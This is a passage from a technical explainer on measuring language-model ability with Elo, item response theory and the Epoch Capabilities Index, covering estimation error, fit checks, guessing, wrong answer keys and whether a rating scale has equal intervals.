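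Researchers often combine these methods. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used priors to estimate the question parameters marginally, then gave each model its most probable ability under a bell-curve prior. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* fits abilities and question parameters jointly, using priors to keep the estimates stable when questions far outnumber models.

### Why dozens of models are too few for 2PL

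With 50 models, the analyst has to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination from 50 ones and zeros. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for a question with a true discrimination of 1, assuming that the models' abilities are already known, centre on the question's difficulty and have a standard deviation of one logit.

| Models tested | Margin for difficulty (Elo points) | Margin for discrimination |
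|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±106 | ±0.73 |
| 200 | ±53 | ±0.37 |
| 1,000 | ±24 | ±0.16 |

With 50 models, an ordinary question could easily get an estimate of 0.4 or 1.6, and a right answer to it would count far too little or far too much. The margins of error are even wider for questions that nearly all the models get right or nearly all get wrong. Related models also provide less information than the same number of independent ones, and testing one model repeatedly doesn't increase the number of test-takers.

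If every model above a certain ability solves a question and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much chance patterns like this inflate the estimates. They split their models at random into two halves of nearly 100 each, picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half and checked the same questions in the other. Without priors on the question parameters, the questions kept only 28% of their discrimination on the refusal benchmark AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, so their high estimates were mostly due to chance. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%.

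Option probabilities can partly make up for a shortage of models, because knowing that a model gave the correct option a 90% probability provides more information than knowing only that it answered correctly. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with such probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong results improved the question parameters slightly more than adding 100 further right-or-wrong models. The simulations assumed that both kinds of result had the same average, but in the real data they did not. For 22 models with both kinds of record, right-or-wrong results tended to give higher abilities, so the two should not be mixed without checking for such a shift.

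### Should questions that don't fit be dropped?

Rasch's followers and other IRT researchers disagree about what to do when questions differ in discrimination. Rasch's followers hold that questions must meet the standard set by the Rasch model, while the others hold that the equation should describe the questions as they are. Truong and Koyejo call these positions prescriptive and descriptive, respectively.

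The prescriptive side's best argument is that without equal discriminations, questions have no fixed order of difficulty. The questions with a = 0.5 and a = 2 in the first table have the same β, but a model one logit below it has a 38% chance of answering the flat question correctly and a 12% chance on the steep one. For a model one logit above, the chances are 62% and 88%. The steep question is therefore harder than the flat one for the weaker model but easier for the stronger model. The measured gap between two models then depends on which questions they answered, and on this view the test doesn't measure a single thing.

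On a leaderboard that uses 2PL, adding new models can change the estimated discriminations and so reverse the order of two older models whose answers haven't changed. This can't happen under the Rasch model if every model has answered every question, because the order then always follows the number of right answers.

The descriptive side can reply that the Rasch rule sometimes discards the best questions. If the other questions have a discrimination of 1, a question with a discrimination of 2 breaks the rule, even though it provides four times as much information about models whose ability matches its difficulty. Removing every question that doesn't fit the equation could also remove whole topics, so that the benchmark no longer covers the skill it was meant to test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reported a tenfold range of discriminations, which suggests that strict selection could remove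 many of a benchmark's questions.

Both sides have reason to inspect a question with a very low or negative discrimination, since it may have a wrong answer key. For the other questions, the choice between equal and estimated weights depends more on the amount of data than on principle. Fifty models are too few to tell which questions deserve twice the weight, so equal weights are probably safer. With several hundred fairly independent models, ignoring large differences in discrimination is harder to justify. A prior that holds the discriminations tightly around 1 offers a compromise, because it makes the 2PL fit almost a Rasch fit but lets it depart further as evidence accumulates. This solves the statistical problem, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who considers equal discrimination part of the definition of measurement.

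### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The same curve can connect whole benchmarks when results on single questions aren't available. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used it to combine 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairs. The research institute Epoch AI, where several of them work, uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

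score = 1 / (1 + e^−α_b(C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

This looks like 2PL, but the slope has a different meaning because it also reflects the spread of difficulty among a benchmark's questions. Suppose all the questions have a discrimination of 1, but half lie two logits below the middle of the scale and half lie two logits above. In the middle, the benchmark's average score then rises only as steeply as the curve for a single question with a discrimination of 0.42. A benchmark may therefore have a shallow slope because it covers a wide range of levels, rather than because its questions are poor.

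Epoch AI gives two examples with the same difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points from a 20% score to an 80% score | about 35 | about 13 |

Near the middle of the curve, an error of 10 percentage points in a score corresponds to about 5 ECI points on WeirdML and 2 on ARC-AGI.

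### Linking models that share no benchmark

Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through models that took both tests. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1:

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | – |
| Linking model | 90% | 20% |
| New model | – | 50% |

The distance between a model and a benchmark is the natural logarithm of the score's odds, divided by the slope. The linking model is 22 points above benchmark X and 14 below benchmark Y, so Y is 36 points harder than X. The old model is 4 points above X and the new model is level with Y, so the new model is about 32 points above the old one.

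The result of such a chain depends on every link. If Y's slope were 0.2, the gap would be 25 points instead of 32. If the linking model had scored 92% on X instead of 90%, the gap would grow by more than 2 points, because a small change in score near the ceiling implies a large change in ability. The fit therefore uses many overlapping models and estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues removed models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because looser requirements produced more models with implausible capability estimates.

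They also caution that the estimated difficulties of the hardest benchmarks are probably too high. Most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is nearly flat, so the scores give little information about how much more ability a model would need to score 50%.

### From least squares to a Bayesian fit

The original paper chose the parameters that minimized the squared errors in the scores, with a small penalty on large values. To fix the scale, it gave the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The index itself has a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For any other model,

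ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Claude) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Claude)

Epoch AI's current method is Bayesian. It gives capabilities and difficulties wide, flat priors, which hardly pull models towards the average. The priors on the slopes are more restrictive, and the program estimates their spread from all the benchmarks together. The fit requires the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1. The program then converts each plausible set of values to the 130-and-150 scale. A model's published ECI is the average of its values across these sets, and its interval contains the middle 90% of those values.

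The new method also gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100% than to errors of the same size near 50%, whereas least squares weights them equally. It models the scatter of actual scores around the expected score with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for numbers between 0 and 1, and each benchmark has its own amount of scatter. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, it is 6 points at 90% and under 3 at 98%, so a 2-point error is more significant at 98%. To enter the index, a model now needs at least four normalized scores between 0.1 and 0.9, so four nearly perfect scores on old benchmarks are not enough.

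The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI lists o3 at 147.1 (interval 145.3 to 148.5) and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap. The frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 2.5-point gap between the two models equals about two months of progress.

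### What can shift an ECI score

A benchmark, like a single question, is most useful for measuring a model that scores near 50% on it. Epoch AI describes results on harder benchmarks as more informative about general capability. This is true for the strongest models, because they score near the maximum on easy benchmarks. An easy benchmark can be more informative about a weak model, which would score near zero on the hard ones.

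The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Because the fit uses average scores, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any answers. A fit to individual questions wouldn't have this problem. Ho and colleagues tested the effect of benchmark choice by repeatedly dropping benchmarks at random. The median estimate of the pace of progress was 0.54 units a year on the paper's original scale, compared with 0.55 using all the benchmarks, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. This is better evidence for the overall trend than for the order of two closely ranked models.

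Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks or publish only their best results. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading companies had reported than on ones they had not. That is about two and a half months of progress, but the difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI reduces the effect of selective reporting by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards. A model's score can still change when its own results do not, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together and includes each new model or benchmark in the same fit.

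## Checking whether one scale fits the answers

Software will turn any response matrix into ratings, even if no single scale describes the answers. The table lists the checks to run before publishing a fitted Elo rating or an IRT ability.

| Check | Sign of trouble | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equal discrimination | 2PL predicts hidden answers clearly better than the Rasch model | Use 2PL if there are enough models to estimate it |
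| One ability | A model does much better on one kind of question than its rating predicts | Publish separate ratings |
| Guessing | Weak models level off near 25% on hard four-option questions | Add a floor to the expected score |
| Unanimous questions | Every model passes, or every model fails | Leave them out of the fit and report how many there were |
| Duplicates and related models | The fit's errors on two questions, or for two models, rise and fall together | Keep one of each, or resample whole groups |
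| Answer key | Strong models miss the question more often than weak ones | Have a person review it |
| Equal intervals | A comparison of gains changes under a different curve | Report odds instead of amounts of ability |

### Equal discrimination

Elo and the Rasch model (1PL) assume equal discrimination, unlike 2PL and 3PL. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, compared the three on answers from about 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They used two translated benchmarks: MGSM, with 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU, with 400 questions in seven languages and six subject areas. They fitted each equation separately to every language of MGSM and every combination of language and subject in MMLU, which makes 53 sets of answers. Four of them show the range of results:

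| Questions | Loss, 1PL | Loss, 2PL | Loss, 3PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, STEM, English | 0.178 | 0.125 | 0.122 |
| MMLU, humanities, English | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| MGSM, English | 0.420 | 0.383 | 0.381 |
| MGSM, Telugu | 0.284 | 0.236 | 0.244 |

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the fitted equation gave to the answer that occurred. A loss of 0.178 means a typical p of 84%, and 0.125 means 88%.

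2PL had a lower loss than 1PL on all 53 sets, and 3PL had a lower loss than 2PL on 43. This is weak evidence for the more complex equations, because each includes the simpler one as a special case, so its best fit can never be worse on the answers used for fitting. When 3PL does worse, as on the humanities questions, either the program stopped before reaching the best fit or its priors shifted the estimates away from it.

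AIC and BIC give a rough check on whether the improvement justifies the extra parameters. On the English STEM questions, 2PL lowers the loss by 0.053 per answer, which raises the log-likelihood by 5.5 units per question over 103 models. The AIC threshold is 1 unit per added parameter, and the BIC threshold is about 4.5 if each answer is treated as an observation, so 2PL meets both. 3PL gains only another 0.3 units and meets neither. On English MGSM, 2PL gains 3.8 units, which meets the AIC threshold but not the BIC one.

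With fewer models, fit comparisons usually favor the simpler equation. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, found that BIC preferred 1PL to 2PL on 21 of 25 benchmarks. On the other four, the 2PL fits had sampling problems. But most of these benchmarks had results from only 12 models, too few to estimate discriminations, so the true discriminations could still differ a lot.

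Dhar and colleagues also tested the equations on new models. They fitted each equation to 80% of the models, kept the half of the questions that were most informative under that equation, and checked whether accuracy on that half ranked the remaining models as the full benchmark did. On MMLU, the median rank correlation was 1.00 for 1PL, 0.83 for 2PL and 0.69 for 3PL, against about 0.70 for a random half. On MGSM, all three were between 0.95 and 0.97. This is a good reason to use 1PL for shortening a benchmark. It is weaker evidence about which equation estimates ability best, because the target was plain accuracy, which gives every question equal weight.

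Discriminations also carried over poorly from one translation to another. Between two languages of MGSM, the average rank correlation was 0.50 for difficulty and 0.10 for discrimination. Noise doesn't fully explain the low correlation for discrimination, because within one language, estimates from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.61. An analyst should therefore not reuse weights from the English version of a test in another language.

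The most direct check is to hide a random tenth of the answers, fit each equation to the rest, and compare the losses on the hidden answers. If 2PL's loss isn't clearly lower, equal weights are good enough.

### One ability

Two models with the same total can be good at different things:

| | 50 algebra questions | 50 history questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 right | 20 right | 60 |
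| Model B | 20 right | 40 right | 60 |

If the test had 80 algebra questions and 20 history questions instead, A would get about 72 right and B about 48. If other models found all the questions equally hard, A would lead by 178 Elo points. 2PL can't describe these models either. It allows some questions to separate models more sharply than others, but the abler model still has the better chance on every question. As with circular votes, no single number per model can reproduce the results.

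To find such cases, an analyst can add up a model's fitted chances of answering each question of one kind correctly, then compare the sum with the number it got right. Here, a single scale predicts 30 right answers in algebra for model A, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. Model A got 40 right, almost three standard deviations above the prediction.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found an extreme example in the results of 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. One task, Web of Lies, has 122 questions with the answer "Yes" and 128 with the answer "No":

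| Model | "Yes" questions right | "No" questions right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 | 0 | 49% |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 | 128 | 51% |
| calme | 111 | 118 | 92% |

The first two rows show what a model would score if it gave the same answer every time. Neither model shows any ability to solve the task, even though their accuracies look middling.

Luo and colleagues extend the Rasch model by placing models and questions on a map and subtracting the distance between each model and question from the log-odds of a right answer. They also estimate how much each model gains or loses depending on which answer is correct. Two models, a variant of Phi-3-mini and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, differed by only 14 right answers out of 5,761. Removing this estimated effect moved the Phi-3-mini variant from 396th to 814th place and the distilled model from 344th to 97th.

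The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better. In a separate test of 17 models, a similar adjustment lowered the rank correlation with a ranking based on the text of the options, rather than their letters, from 0.98 to 0.88. Disagreements between models are also easy to overinterpret. The Phi and DeepSeek models had different results on 37% of the questions, but two equally able models with their accuracy would differ on 49% if all the questions were equally hard and the models answered independently. Hidden answers provide better evidence. In a sample of 100 models, adding the map lowered the loss on hidden answers from 0.354 to 0.332, even after the fit had accounted for tasks and answer categories. This improvement is real but small, raising the typical probability given to the actual answer from 70% to 72%.

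A quicker check is the inversion rate, the share of cases in which the overall stronger of two models does worse on a question. Sun and colleagues accept a response matrix if this rate is at most 30%. The threshold works when each model has tried each question many times. With one attempt per question, even results decided by coin flips would pass, because the stronger model would fail while the weaker one succeeded only 25% of the time. GAIA, one of their benchmarks with single attempts, had a rate of 25.1%.

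A single scale can also fail to fit when questions are translated. Dhar and colleagues aligned each language with English using the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks were most stable, then tested the others. On average, 48% of the MGSM questions and 32% of the MMLU questions had become significantly easier or harder relative to the rest. For MMLU in Swahili, the share was 69%. A multilingual leaderboard can give each stable question the same difficulty in every language and estimate a separate difficulty per language for each question that shifts.

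### Several abilities

The usual extension gives each model two or more abilities and each question a weight for each of them:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d))

where d sets how hard the question is. A model weak in one ability can make up for it with the other. If algebra questions have a large a₁ and history questions a large a₂, models A and B no longer need the same chance on every question.

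Fitting more than one ability takes far more data. Sun and colleagues tried fitting two and three abilities on each of 15 small benchmarks, and 28 of the 30 fits failed to converge. This may be partly because swapping or rotating the axes doesn't change the predictions, so separate runs can find different axes even when they predict the same answers.

A 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index, made outside Epoch AI, ran into the same difficulty. It uses four axes: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The aim was to put people and models on the same scales. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, and one axis can't fit both patterns.

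Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks had scores, and without further assumptions, different runs produced different axes. The researchers required experts to be at least as good as non-experts on every axis, and treated it as more likely that each new release in a model family would improve on the last. All ten runs then found the same axes, although four runs placed some human groups and older models differently on the agentic axis. The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did. Its profiles still depend partly on the added assumptions, especially for new models with few scores.

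Researchers can also decide in advance which abilities each question needs. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, had a language model label mathematics questions with 35 abilities, such as algebra or multi-step problem solving, and had experts check the scheme and a sample of the labels. They then estimated a profile of these abilities for each of 41 models. The profiles predicted answers to unseen questions with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark. A single ability can also predict unseen answers well, so this result doesn't show that the models have 35 separate abilities. Estimates were unreliable for abilities with fewer than ten questions, and only 19 of the 35 had more than ten in all three benchmarks. Separate ratings for a few large subjects are usually better than a long profile.

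### Guessing

As noted earlier, Elo without a guessing correction puts a model that can only guess on four-option questions 191 points below them, however hard they are. A weak model therefore gets a higher rating from a harder test. In this example, the questions' ratings are correct and the models guess whenever they don't know the answer:

| Rating of the questions | Fitted rating of a weak model (true rating 1200) | Fitted rating of a strong model (true rating 2000) | Apparent gap |
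|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 1289 | 2050 | 762 |
| 1600 | 1468 | 2054 | 587 |
| 2000 | 1816 | 2089 | 273 |

If both models take the same test, guessing shrinks the gap between their ratings but on average doesn't change their order. The order can change when models take different tests. The weak model would be rated 1816 based on the hardest questions, and would rank above a model correctly rated 1700 on questions without answer options.

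An analyst can look for a floor by checking how often the weakest models solve the hardest questions, with difficulty judged from other models' answers. If the rate levels off near 25%, the expected score needs the correction for guessing described earlier. If it levels off lower, a fixed floor of 25% is too high.

### Questions that every model passes or fails

A question that no model solves, or that every model solves, has no finite difficulty estimate, because a more extreme value always fits better. The answers show only that the question lies above or below all the tested models on the scale.

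Most programs still print a number. As shown earlier, sequential Elo gives such a question a rating that depends on the starting value and K. In a Bayesian fit, the number depends on the prior. Suppose every model has average ability and all of them solve the question:

| Models tested | Standard deviation of the prior on difficulty | Most probable difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 logit | 306 points below average |
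| 100 | 1 logit | 584 points below average |
| 12 | 3 logits | 594 points below average |

Every row uses the same question. Sun and colleagues use a standard deviation of 1 logit, as in the first row. Other programs limit difficulties to a fixed range, which puts unanimous questions at or near the limit.

Removing questions that every model answers the same way doesn't change the order of the models, provided every model answered every question. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, dropped 1,685 of 20,986 questions, or 8%, because every model that wrote out an answer gave the same one. The number of removed questions is worth publishing, since a benchmark with many of them has fewer useful questions than its size suggests. The removed questions should also stay on file, because a stronger or weaker model may later answer them differently, and a question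 that every model fails may have a wrong answer key.

### Near-duplicate questions and related models

The usual margins of error assume that answers are independent once ability and difficulty are known. Suppose a test has 100 questions whose difficulty equals a model's ability, which gives a 95% margin of ±68 Elo points. If the test also includes three near-copies of each question, and the model always gets all four versions right or all four wrong, the extra 300 answers add no information and the margin should still be ±68, but the software counts 400 answers and reports ±34.

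Answers to similar questions rarely match so completely. If questions come in groups of m, and the fit's errors within a group have a correlation of r, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the intervals should be about 1.5 times as wide. Duplicates can also distort a 2PL fit. Because their answers are strongly correlated, the fit may give them high discriminations and shift the ability scale towards whatever they test.

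Related models do the same to question difficulties. Suppose 60 of 100 models are variants of one base model and always answer alike. Their shared answers then carry 60% of the weight in every question's success rate, and the difficulty estimates are only as precise as estimates from fewer than three independent, equally weighted models. Keeping only one of the 60 variants raises that number to 41.

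An analyst can find duplicate questions by subtracting the fitted chance of a correct answer from each score (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and correlating the differences for every pair of questions. The same calculation for pairs of models finds related models. Correlating the raw scores is less informative, because any two strong models will agree on easy questions. Land and Bikel nevertheless used raw scores, and chose 114 models so that no pair had a correlation of 0.8 or more. They acknowledge that shared training data still makes the effective number of models smaller than 114.

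### Wrong answer keys

Suppose the correct answer is C but the answer key lists B. Strong models choose C and the benchmark marks them wrong, while weak models sometimes guess B and get credit. The success rate then falls as ability rises, which 2PL can describe only with a negative discrimination. Elo and the Rasch model can't represent a falling curve, so they make the question look hard. Programs that require positive discriminations, as Dhar and colleagues' did, tend to estimate a value near zero instead.

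Land and Bikel give each question a ceiling, the success rate that even an extremely strong model would not exceed. They fit the question once with a ceiling of 100% and once with a ceiling of 0%, so that the second curve starts at the guessing rate and falls to zero. If the falling curve fits better, they flag the question. They tested this on seven benchmarks and compared it with simpler methods:

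| Method | Share of the top 200 flagged questions with wrong keys |
|---|---|
| Compare a rising and a falling curve | 95% |
| Count how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key | 91.5% |
| Lowest discrimination in a plain 2PL fit | 72.5% |

These figures leave out ambiguous questions. Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models, to decide which keys were wrong. The method itself flags questions on which strong models disagree with the key, so this check is not independent of the method and the percentages may be too high. The method was less accurate with fewer models, as the share of wrong keys among the top 100 fell from 98% with all 114 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

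Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key works nearly as well and takes one line of code. With either method, a person should review the flagged questions before anyone changes the key, because strong models sometimes make the same plausible mistake. If the key is wrong, the analyst should correct it or drop the question for every model, then refit the ratings.

### Does 100 points mean the same amount everywhere?

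A 100-point gain multiplies the odds of success by 1.8 at any point on an Elo or Rasch scale, but people disagree about whether it also represents the same increase in ability everywhere. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, explains that if a gain from 15 to 20 points on a school test is not the same as one from 25 to 30, conclusions about which pupils improved more depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The same applies to claims that AI progress is speeding up, or that one developer improved its model more than another.

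Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, argue that the Rasch model can measure ability on a scale with equal intervals. We can't add two people's abilities the way we add weights by putting objects together on a balance. But in the Rasch model, success depends on ability plus the easiness of the question, so the theory of conjoint measurement lets us measure a difference in ability by the difference in easiness that offsets it.

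The theory also makes predictions that don't depend on the shape of the curve. Suppose model B does at least as well on question 1 as model A does on question 2, and model C does at least as well on question 2 as B does on question 3. If ability and easiness add up, C must do at least as well on question 1 as A does on question 3. This rule is called double cancellation, and frequent violations of it would be evidence against an equal-interval scale.

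Perline and colleagues tried the approach on nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released prisoners. A method that assumed only additivity and derived the curve from the data gave person estimates that correlated 0.997 with those from the Rasch model. But in another test, the difficulty of six of the nine items varied with the person's total score, so the data did not fully fit the model. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) takes the prescriptive view that such items should be changed, and holds that a test that fits the model well puts people and questions on an invariant interval scale.

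Other papers are more cautious. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) argues that the Rasch model could in principle yield such a scale, but that fitting the model does not guarantee one. *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (Domingue, 2014) notes that the rules are hard to verify when answers contain random error. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* studies samples of 250 and 1,000 test-takers, but many language-model benchmarks have results from far fewer models.

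The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* rejects equal intervals for AI capability. It argues that the assumed curve creates the intervals. Consider four models that solve 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% of a set of equally hard questions:

| Step | Elo or Rasch curve | Bell curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 174 points | 0.62 units | 23 percentage points |
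| 73% to 88% | 174 points | 0.56 units | 15 percentage points |
| 88% to 95% | 174 points | 0.49 units | 7 percentage points |

The three steps are equal only on the first curve, and it is often impossible to tell from the data which curve is right. According to the essay, in the paper behind the Epoch index, a clipped straight line fit the benchmark scores about as well (R² of 0.868) as the usual curve did (0.864).

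Even when a model fits the answers perfectly, we still have to choose a scale. Bradley and Terry's "worth" makes the same predictions as Elo, but it grows tenfold with every 400 Elo points. A language model that gains 100 Elo points a year therefore improves at a constant rate in Elo but at an increasing rate in worth. Defenders of the Rasch scale can reply that log-odds are the natural unit, because only the difference between two models' log-odds of answering correctly is the same for every question. The essay accepts this for questions with equal discrimination, but objects that the scale then measures success on those questions, which may not rise in proportion to the skill they are meant to test.

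The sceptics have the better argument about amounts of ability, because even a successful test of additivity would only establish equal steps in success on the questions. The dispute affects comparisons of gains at different levels, but not rankings or predicted success rates. If one model rises from 1200 to 1300 and another from 1700 to 1790, the first model's odds of success have grown by a larger factor, but we can't tell from the ratings which model gained more skill.

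## How closely Elo, IRT and accuracy agree

Elo ratings, IRT abilities and plain accuracy usually put language models in nearly the same order, and published rank correlations between them are often above 0.99. But when every model has answered every question, a fitted Elo or Rasch rating always ranks the models by their number of right answers, so a high correlation is then little evidence that the ratings are good.

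It also helps to know how much reordering a given correlation allows. Spearman's rank correlation for n models is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two lists.

| Models | Two neighbours swap places | One model drops six places |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.964 | 0.250 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 0.968 |
| 29 | 0.9995 | 0.990 |
| 61 | 0.99995 | 0.999 |

In a long list, a model can fall a long way without much effect on the correlation.

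### When every model answers every question

In AGI-Elo, Sun and colleagues compared Glicko ratings with the usual score on six datasets. They matched each competitor against every test case.

| Dataset | Task | Competitors | Rank correlation | Mean prediction error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 20 | 1.0000 | 6.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 20 | 0.9985 | 4.5 |
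| ImageNet | Naming objects in photos | 20 | 0.9985 | 4.8 |
| COCO | Locating objects in photos | 20 | 1.0000 | 1.7 |
| Waymo | Predicting traffic | 7 | 1.0000 | 3.5 |
| NAVSIM | Planning a drive | 7 | 1.0000 | 5.5 |

With 20 models, a rank correlation of 0.9985 means that a single pair of neighbours swapped places. One pass of Glicko over the shuffled answers therefore ranked the models almost exactly as a full fit would. This is a useful check on the procedure, since sequential methods can depend on match order, but it doesn't show that the ratings are meaningful. Even if the response matrix were filled by tossing coins, the fitted ratings would still rank the models exactly by accuracy.

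Sun and colleagues also take the results as support for transitivity, which their method assumes when it compares two models through the questions both have answered. But the correlation can be perfect even when, as in an earlier example, models are good at different subjects and no single scale fits:

| | 50 algebra questions | 50 history questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 right | 20 right | 65 |
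| Model B | 20 right | 40 right | 60 |
| Model C | 30 right | 25 right | 55 |

Fitted ratings would rank A first, B second and C third, as accuracy does, so the rank correlation between the two would be 1. That correlation does not show that B is the worst of the three at algebra and the best at history.

The prediction errors seem to be a better test, although they are too small because they were calculated from the same answers that produced the ratings. For each model, Sun and colleagues grouped the questions by rating and compared the share the model got right in each group with the share predicted by the model's rating. With an error of 6.6 points, for example, a model predicted to get 80% right got about 73% or 87%.

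Coin tosses illustrate this problem too. Suppose 20 models answer thousands of questions at random, each with a 50% chance of being right. On some questions, 14 of the 20 will be right by luck, and those questions will get low ratings. The fitted ratings then predict that the models get 70% of these questions right, which matches their actual score, so the error is close to zero. But a 21st model that also answered at random would get only about 50% of them right.

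MMLU has the largest error of the six datasets, and guessing may be part of the reason. The ratings give the best model a 16% chance of answering the hardest question correctly, but picking one of the four options at random would give it 25%. Setting a minimum probability of 25% would remove this kind of error without changing the order of the models.

The study also reports the rank correlation between the test cases' ratings and the models' average scores on them. It ranges from −0.9685 on ImageNet to −0.9999 on COCO (the sign is negative because hard cases have high ratings and low scores). Ties in average score, rather than a fault in Glicko, may explain the weaker correlation on ImageNet. If all 20 models correctly labelled the same 40% of the photos, those photos would have the same average score but slightly different ratings, and this alone would limit the correlation to about −0.97.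 Ties are much rarer on COCO because it gives partial credit.

### A correlation of 0.997 and a six-place drop

For DiagnosticIQ, De Silva and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.997 between the Elo ratings of 29 models and their accuracy averaged over 16 types of equipment. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is 0.993.

The paper may have compared its ratings with plain accuracy. It lists an accuracy beside each of the top ten ratings and labels it as the average over equipment types, but the numbers are plain accuracies. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, is listed at 77.4%, while its average over equipment types on these questions is 73.5%. If the correlations use the same column, we should expect a value near 1 from a complete response matrix. The paper's fit drops ties, so its ranking could have differed from the ranking by accuracy,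 but it hardly did.

The high Pearson correlation is also expected, because nearly all the models have accuracies between 26% and 78%, and in that range log-odds increase almost linearly with accuracy.

Llama 3.1 405B, the exception mentioned earlier, is 24th by Elo, and De Silva and colleagues place it 18th by average accuracy. A six-place drop among 29 models would keep the rank correlation at or below 0.990, as the table of rank correlations shows, so the comparison that gave 0.997 can't have included one. The paper's main leaderboard puts the model 22nd by average accuracy, which would make the drop only two places. Another of the paper's tables has the model 18th among 23, so most likely someone compared its place in that list with its place in the list of 29.

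The paper also expects Elo to hold up better than average accuracy when the mix of questions changes. DiagnosticIQ contains the material for a direct test, because a version called Pro has the same kind of questions with ten answer options instead of four. Every model but one did worse on it. If difficulty were all that had changed, the models would have kept their order, apart from chance. Two of them did not:

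| | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70.2% | 26.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 57.3% | 31.4% |
| o1's lead, from the log-odds of these accuracies | 98 points | −45 points |

Both a rating and accuracy from the four-option version would have predicted the wrong winner on the ten-option version. The extra options tested something at which o1 was weaker, perhaps the ability to reject many plausible alternatives, rather than just making every question harder.

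### What comparisons in education add

Educational researchers have compared Elo with Rasch estimates where most students answer different questions, and Kandemir and colleagues summarize several of these studies. In one, difficulty estimates from Elo, the Rasch model and the share of correct answers all came closer to the true difficulties as the number of answers grew. In another, Elo and joint maximum likelihood gave nearly identical difficulties. Elo also performed about as well as the Rasch model in simulations.

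Elo and Rasch use the same equation, so these studies mainly test whether quick updates after each answer lose much compared with a full fit. They suggest that little is lost once there are enough answers. How many are enough can be estimated roughly. Suppose the true difficulties have a standard deviation of one logit, the test-takers' abilities are known, and E(1 − E) averages 0.2, where E is the expected score. A good estimate of difficulty would then correlate with the truth as follows:

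| Answers per question | Correlation with true difficulty |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 |

With 20 language models, Elo and Rasch estimates of question difficulty could correlate almost perfectly with each other while each correlated only 0.89 with the true difficulties. Both methods use the same 20 answers to each question, so they share the same chance errors. Agreement between two methods on one set of data therefore can't show that either is accurate.

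Kandemir and colleagues ran a more demanding test on the French medical training site described earlier. They rated students from six months of practice, then predicted the students' results on a mock exam of 372 questions that none of them had seen. The practice data covered only about 1% of the possible pairs of student and question. Elo predicted the exam results about as well as logistic regression, a more established method. Predicting results on new questions is much better evidence than a rank correlation on old ones, although this test involved thousands of students rather than a few dozen models.

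### When raw rates and IRT disagree

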